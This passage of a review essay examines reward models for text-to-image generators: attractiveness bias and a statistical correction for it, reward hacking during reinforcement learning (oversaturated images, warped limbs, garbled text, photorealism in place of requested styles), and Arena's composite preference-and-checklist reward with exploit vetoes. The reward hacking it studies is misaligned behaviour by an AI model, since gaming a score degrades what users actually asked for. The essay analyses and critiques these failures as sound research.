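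An experiment on images could vary all three sources at once. Researchers would prepare two sets of face pairs, one in which the more attractive face is usually better drawn and one in which attractiveness and drawing quality are unrelated. They would randomly assign annotators to judge either fidelity or aesthetics, and have both groups label both sets. They would then train CLIP and BLIP on each of the four resulting sets of labels and test the eight reward models on the same new faces. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

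Comparing models that differ only in their instructions would show how much the annotators' judgements matter. The same comparison would work for the images and the backbone. Another model could be trained on labels from a fixed rule that counts only visible faults. If it still favoured attractive faces, the annotators' taste could not be the reason.

### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

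Mannering and colleagues propose correcting the score without retraining the reward model. They first fine-tuned a vision network to predict how attractive a face is, which gives each image a number A. If S is the original score, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

where β₀ is negative if the original score favours attractive faces. They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

(S − Ŝ)² + λ × I(A; Ŝ)

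The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. It is zero when they are independent. A larger λ removes more of the dependence but changes the scores more.

They generated 10,000 faces with each of five generators, used 1,000 to fit the correction and tested it on the other 9,000. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four reward models and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

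To use the method, someone must know which attribute is causing the problem, decide that it should not count, and have a way to measure it. The attractiveness predictor matched the yes-or-no labels on 81% of held-out photographs, and Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects the judgements of particular groups of annotators. If the predictor also rates distorted faces as unattractive, the correction will remove part of a penalty that those faces should receive. The researchers want attractiveness to affect the score only when the prompt specifies it, so the system must also recognise such prompts, but they tested only prompts that did not specify it.

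They evaluated the correction by how much the correlation fell and how little the scores changed, not by agreement with human choices. Small changes were almost guaranteed, because a correlation of 0.33 means attractiveness accounts for only 11% of the variation in scores. Reducing the correlation to 0.09 with this formula leaves the old and new scores correlated at about 0.97. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 8% of randomly drawn pairs change order. Nobody has checked whether people would agree with the new order in those pairs.

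Ordinary preference labels would be a poor test of a correction for facial attractiveness, because if annotators favour attractive faces, a successful correction should make the scores match their choices less often. Researchers could instead damage the more attractive face in each pair by a known amount, so that which picture is better drawn doesn't depend on taste. They could then count how often the better-drawn picture gets the higher score before and after the correction.

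Mannering and colleagues fitted the correction separately for each generator, so it also does not fix leaderboards. The best value of β₁ cancels the average effect of β₀A, which leaves each generator's average score essentially the same. A generator that makes every face more attractive would keep its whole advantage. Removing that advantage would require fitting one β₀ and one β₁ to the images from all the generators together.

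## What happens when generators are trained on these rewards

Training a generator on a score that favours attractive faces pushes it to make faces more attractive. More generally, training can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not improve.

### Why small errors grow

For a given prompt, the generator that maximises the usual training objective, with its penalty β for departing from the original generator, produces image x with a probability proportional to

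p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where p₀(x) is the original generator's probability of producing x. Suppose the original generator makes sunlit and overcast versions of a scene equally often and people like them equally, but the reward model scores the sunlit version 0.3 higher. It then predicts that 57% of people would pick the sunlit picture instead of 50%, an error that hardly affects its agreement with human labels. With β = 0.1, the generator that maximises the objective makes about 20 sunlit pictures for every overcast one. Real training runs stop short of this point, but they move towards it.

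Wrong weights have a similar effect. An annotator might give faithfulness a weight of 2 and beauty a weight of 1, while the reward model has learned 0.5 and 1. Leaving out one requested object to gain one unit of beauty then raises the model's score by 0.5 but lowers the picture's value to her by 1. If few labelled pairs contain such a trade, the error lowers the reward model's accuracy only slightly, but a generator can make the trade for every prompt.

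A reward model can use beauty as a shortcut for judging faithfulness when the two are correlated. Training can break that correlation, because a generator can make images more beautiful without making them more faithful. The generator may also begin to make images unlike any that annotators compared, for which the labels give little guidance.

### Artefacts that raise no alarm

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on four rewards: HPS, a reward model from the same family as HPSv2; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether requested objects are present; ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

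Each reward mostly improved the measures most similar to it. Training on HPS raised HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered scores for correct objects and relations. It also produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and the measurements began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of about 3,000. Training on the object detector or ORM produced simple, object-centred scenes with lower aesthetic scores. Under all four rewards, the generator made structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

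Hong and colleagues then tested whether existing scorers could detect such errors, using 202 pairs in which people had judged one image free of artefacts and the other flawed. HPS scored the artefact-free image higher in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is not clearly better than chance given a standard error of 3.5 points. ImageReward did so in 68% of pairs. The object detector and ORM gave both images the same score in about 70% of pairs. Annotators' instructions probably don't explain HPS's poor result, at least for severe faults, because the HPD v2 guidelines rank badly distorted images lower.

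Their remedy, ArtifactReward, uses a vision-language model's answer to a yes-or-no question about whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". To improve the question, a language model repeatedly rewrote it based on mistakes made on about 200 example images. The final wording does not count deliberate artistic styles as artefacts. ArtifactReward picked the image without artefacts in 80% of the 202 pairs, though this figure is too high if the test reused any of the example images.

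On a benchmark called WISE, GPT-4o rated the larger version of Janus-Pro after training on different rewards:

| Rewards used in training | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS, object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

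Training on HPS alone improved aesthetics but lowered realism and consistency. Adding the object detector raised all three above their starting values, although Hong and colleagues still found unrealistic colours and artefacts in the pictures. ArtifactReward improved realism further but lowered aesthetics somewhat, perhaps because GPT-4o also rates images with strong colours more highly. In the smaller version of Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone improved all three ratings. A weak generator may have enough room for improvement that even a flawed reward helps.

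### Requests for unattractive images

Mannering and colleagues tested what happens when the reward conflicts with the prompt. They used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" with HPSv2.1 as the reward. They optimized the images with ReNO, which adjusts the random noise the generator starts from and leaves its weights unchanged.

After 20 steps, the average attractiveness of 5,000 faces from the generator PixArt-α had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. HPSv2.1 gave higher scores to faces that contradicted the prompt, even though it takes the prompt as an input. Attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69 for another generator, SDXL-Turbo.

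These ratings come from the same attractiveness predictor used for the score correction, and they may partly reflect smoother or cleaner rendering. Rendering alone is unlikely to explain all of PixArt-α's increase, which was about five times the standard deviation of the ratings before optimisation.

Other attributes also changed when Mannering and colleagues optimised 300 PixArt-α images, using prompts for unattractive faces, attractive faces and faces of unspecified attractiveness. According to a classifier, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male, and nearly all of those that changed age group became younger. Attractiveness rose with all three prompts.

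They also fine-tuned two generators, one on HPSv2.1 and one on PickScore, for three passes through the training data. Average attractiveness rose in both. After training on PickScore, faces tended to look younger and more feminine, and the classifier often labelled faces as white that it had previously labelled non-white. Training also removed some artefacts, so it improved fidelity while making these unrequested changes.

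Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly that rewards for universal beauty override users who deliberately want ugly, bleak or abstract pictures. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add two to four qualities that annotators usually mark down, such as poor lighting or negative emotion. Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered version. A vision-language model judged which picture better fitted the altered caption, and its judgements agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

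The reward models then scored both pictures against the altered caption:

| Scorer | Gave the better-fitting picture the higher score |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which learned from captions instead of preferences, did best, so the task does not require exceptional visual understanding. PickScore did much better than the newer HPS models, perhaps because Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts and had more reason to check them. Guo and colleagues also attribute HPSv3's weaker result to its annotator screening and agreement threshold, which remove unusual tastes from the labels.

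Their test of emotions is less convincing. They generated happy pictures and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness. With prompts for the negative emotion, HPSv3 gave the matching picture the higher score in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. But the matching picture was always the edited one, so a penalty for edited pictures would look like a bias against negative emotions. Editing sad pictures to look happy would separate the two explanations.

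Real photographs provide better evidence. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with intentional effects such as blur or film grain, then generated clean pictures of the same content. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.90 points higher on average, even though the prompt it received described the effect. They also report that about 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, lower than images from most modern generators. This comparison is weak because preference pairs that share a prompt don't show how scores for different prompts compare.

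Training on such rewards can change what a generator will produce. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the altered caption matched that caption no better than the picture it made from the original caption. It could still produce happy faces but mostly failed on angry, fearful and sad ones.

One reply is that most people want attractive pictures and a default should suit most people. Guo and colleagues accept such a default but argue that it should not apply when someone explicitly requests something else. A better reply, supported by their results, is that preference training does not have to narrow what a generator can do. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore did not significantly reduce its success with the altered captions (p = 0.57). Flux Krea, tuned to its developers' own taste,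 followed those captions better than the other versions of Flux. The harm therefore seems to depend on which reward developers use and how strongly they optimise it.

Guo and colleagues measured which picture fitted the caption, not which one an annotator would choose, so their tests do not show that the reward models mispredict people. An annotator following the HPD v2 guidelines could correctly rank a beautiful picture above one with the requested blur.

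### Arena's preference model and checklists

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on far more human choices in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They work at Arena, the company behind the LMArena leaderboard, and used about 5 million of its votes, dating from April 2025 to June 2026 and covering more than 100 generators. The reward model adds a single Bradley–Terry score to Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model.

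They first used this score alone to train FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters. The score kept rising, but quality soon levelled off and then fell. Gemini 3.5 Flash, as judge, preferred the tuned generator to the original in at most 50.7% of comparisons. In a separate run on PickScore, the tuned generator was already losing to the original at the first checkpoint they tested. Both tuned generators lost on faithfulness and got worse with further training, while aesthetics held up in the run on Arena's score.

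To correct this, Ban and colleagues added a checklist for each of their 10,000 training prompts. A language model split the prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average, and Qwen3.6-27B answered them for each generated image. The reward is the share of "yes" answers. For a red bicycle leaning against a blue door, the questions might cover the bicycle and its colour, the door and its colour, and whether the bicycle is leaning against the door. A picture with a green door would score 4 out of 5, and one with no door would score 2, because the questions about the door's colour and the leaning would also count as "no" automatically.

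This checklist can also encourage bad pictures. One prompt described toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and faithfulness added a solid wooden horse, presumably because the horse made the toys easier to recognise.

Ban and colleagues therefore wrote a second checklist for unwanted additions. They apply it only when a language model classifies the prompt as strict, meaning the prompt leaves little room for extras. In a check on 400 prompts, people agreed with the model's classification 89.5% of the time. Applying the checklist to every prompt removed harmless background detail and lowered the win rate.

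The combined reward is

R = P + F + g × C

where P is the preference score, F the faithfulness score and C the constraint score, each rescaled by its average and standard deviation over the batch. The switch g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for others. An unusually faithful picture can therefore make up for an equally unusual lack of appeal, however little faithfulness affected the original votes. Ban and colleagues set this balance by design and did not estimate it from people's choices.

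The researchers examined 205 failures and found two recurring exploits: garbled or unrequested text, and photorealism in place of a requested style such as a storybook illustration. They built a detector for each. If a detector finds an exploit that matters for the prompt, it cancels any positive preference score (P). On a prompt that is not strict, this veto would reduce the reward for an image with P = 1.5 and F = 0.5 from 2.0 to 0.5. A negative P stays as it is, and avoiding the exploit adds no reward. When the researchers instead added a reward for passing the detectors, the win rate with Arena's reward model was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

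Gemini's comparisons with the original FLUX.2-dev give these win rates:

| Training reward | With Arena's reward model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraints on strict prompts | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same three rewards with the veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the weights from the runs with and without the veto | 66.0% | 62.6% |

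Training on the faithfulness checklist alone gave a win rate of only 36.6%, and the images had washed-out detail and missing styles. The veto did not raise the overall win rate, but the run that used it won more often on faithfulness and clean lettering.

The benefit of the constraint checklist is uncertain. Ban and colleagues credit it with gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points, but those figures match the gains of the final averaged generators. The table gives 5.3 points with Arena's reward model and 0.4 with PickScore. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the gains were 0.4 and 7.4 points, respectively. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same prompts on which they reported results. On 791 outside prompts, the checklist added only 0.7 points.

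In live, blind voting by people on the Arena leaderboard, FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1133 to 1202 after the full procedure. A 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. If the published margins of about 14 and 13 points are independent 95% intervals, the true gain is probably between 50 and 88 points. The rating was already 1190 before the veto and averaging, so most of the gain preceded those steps.

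Ban and colleagues trained their generator on votes and user prompts from their own company's leaderboard, then tested it on the same leaderboard. Blind voting prevents voters from favouring Arena's entry by name, but the gain may be partly specific to this audience. A test with an independent group of voters and different prompts would show how far it carries over. Hong and colleagues' study is not independent, because the two papers share an author, Cho-Jui Hsieh.

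### Do voters ignore faithfulness?

Arena's reward model may have undervalued faithfulness because voters did, or because it failed to learn from their votes how much they valued it. Ban and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that specific requirements are sparse in the votes, and that a single score lets gains in beauty offset missing content.

Their experiment on the number of votes partly supports this. They trained generators with checklists and reward models trained on different numbers of votes. The win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with about 5.6 million. More votes clearly helped, but all of these runs also used checklists, so the improvement may have little to do with faithfulness. Without checklists, the full set of votes gave a win rate of only 50.7%.

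Rarity is only part of the explanation. If beauty conflicts with faithfulness in 5% of pairs, as in the earlier invented example, 5 million votes would include 250,000 such conflicts, and the standard error of the faithfulness weight would be only about 0.004. An analyst who had measured faithfulness would almost certainly detect its effect. But a reward model has to detect faithfulness for itself, and any particular error, such as a door of the wrong colour, is much rarer than errors in general.

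Arena's reward model probably had much of the necessary ability from the start, since it was trained from Qwen3.6-27B, the same model that answers the checklists. Qwen3.6-27B can evidently check many details when asked about them one at a time, but the reward model may not have learned from the votes how to combine those checks into a single score.

Preference training can also make a model less accurate at choosing between two captions for an image. Su and colleagues tested HPSv3 and the vision-language model it started from on their caption pairs. Accuracy fell from 89.4% before preference training to 76.5% after it, while agreement with ImageRewardDB's labels rose from 56.6% to 66.8%.

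They then trained a smaller reward model on a mixture in which 24% of the pairs were of this kind. It agreed with 66.3% of the ImageRewardDB labels, almost as many as HPSv3, and was much better at choosing the correct caption. Generators trained with it also became more accurate on prompts about objects, colours, positions and counts. A reward model can therefore fit human choices about equally well whether or not it is good at judging faithfulness to the prompt, so training on those choices does little to improve that judgment.

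Voters may still contribute to the problem. Few people would check 18 details before choosing a picture, so someone who cares about faithfulness could overlook a missing object, just as the invented annotator overlooks a malformed hand. The live results don't show whether this happens, because Ban and colleagues entered only generators trained with the checklists. Entering the preference-only generator would show whether voters reject the pictures that Gemini rejected or like them as much as the reward model predicts.

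Arena could also run its faithfulness checklist on both images in a sample of past votes. Regressions could then estimate how much faithfulness affected the votes and the reward model's scores among pairs with similar aesthetics. If faithfulness affected the votes more than the scores, the reward model failed to learn how much it mattered to voters. If it had little effect on either, the reward model copied the voters, who may have missed the errors or noticed them and not minded.
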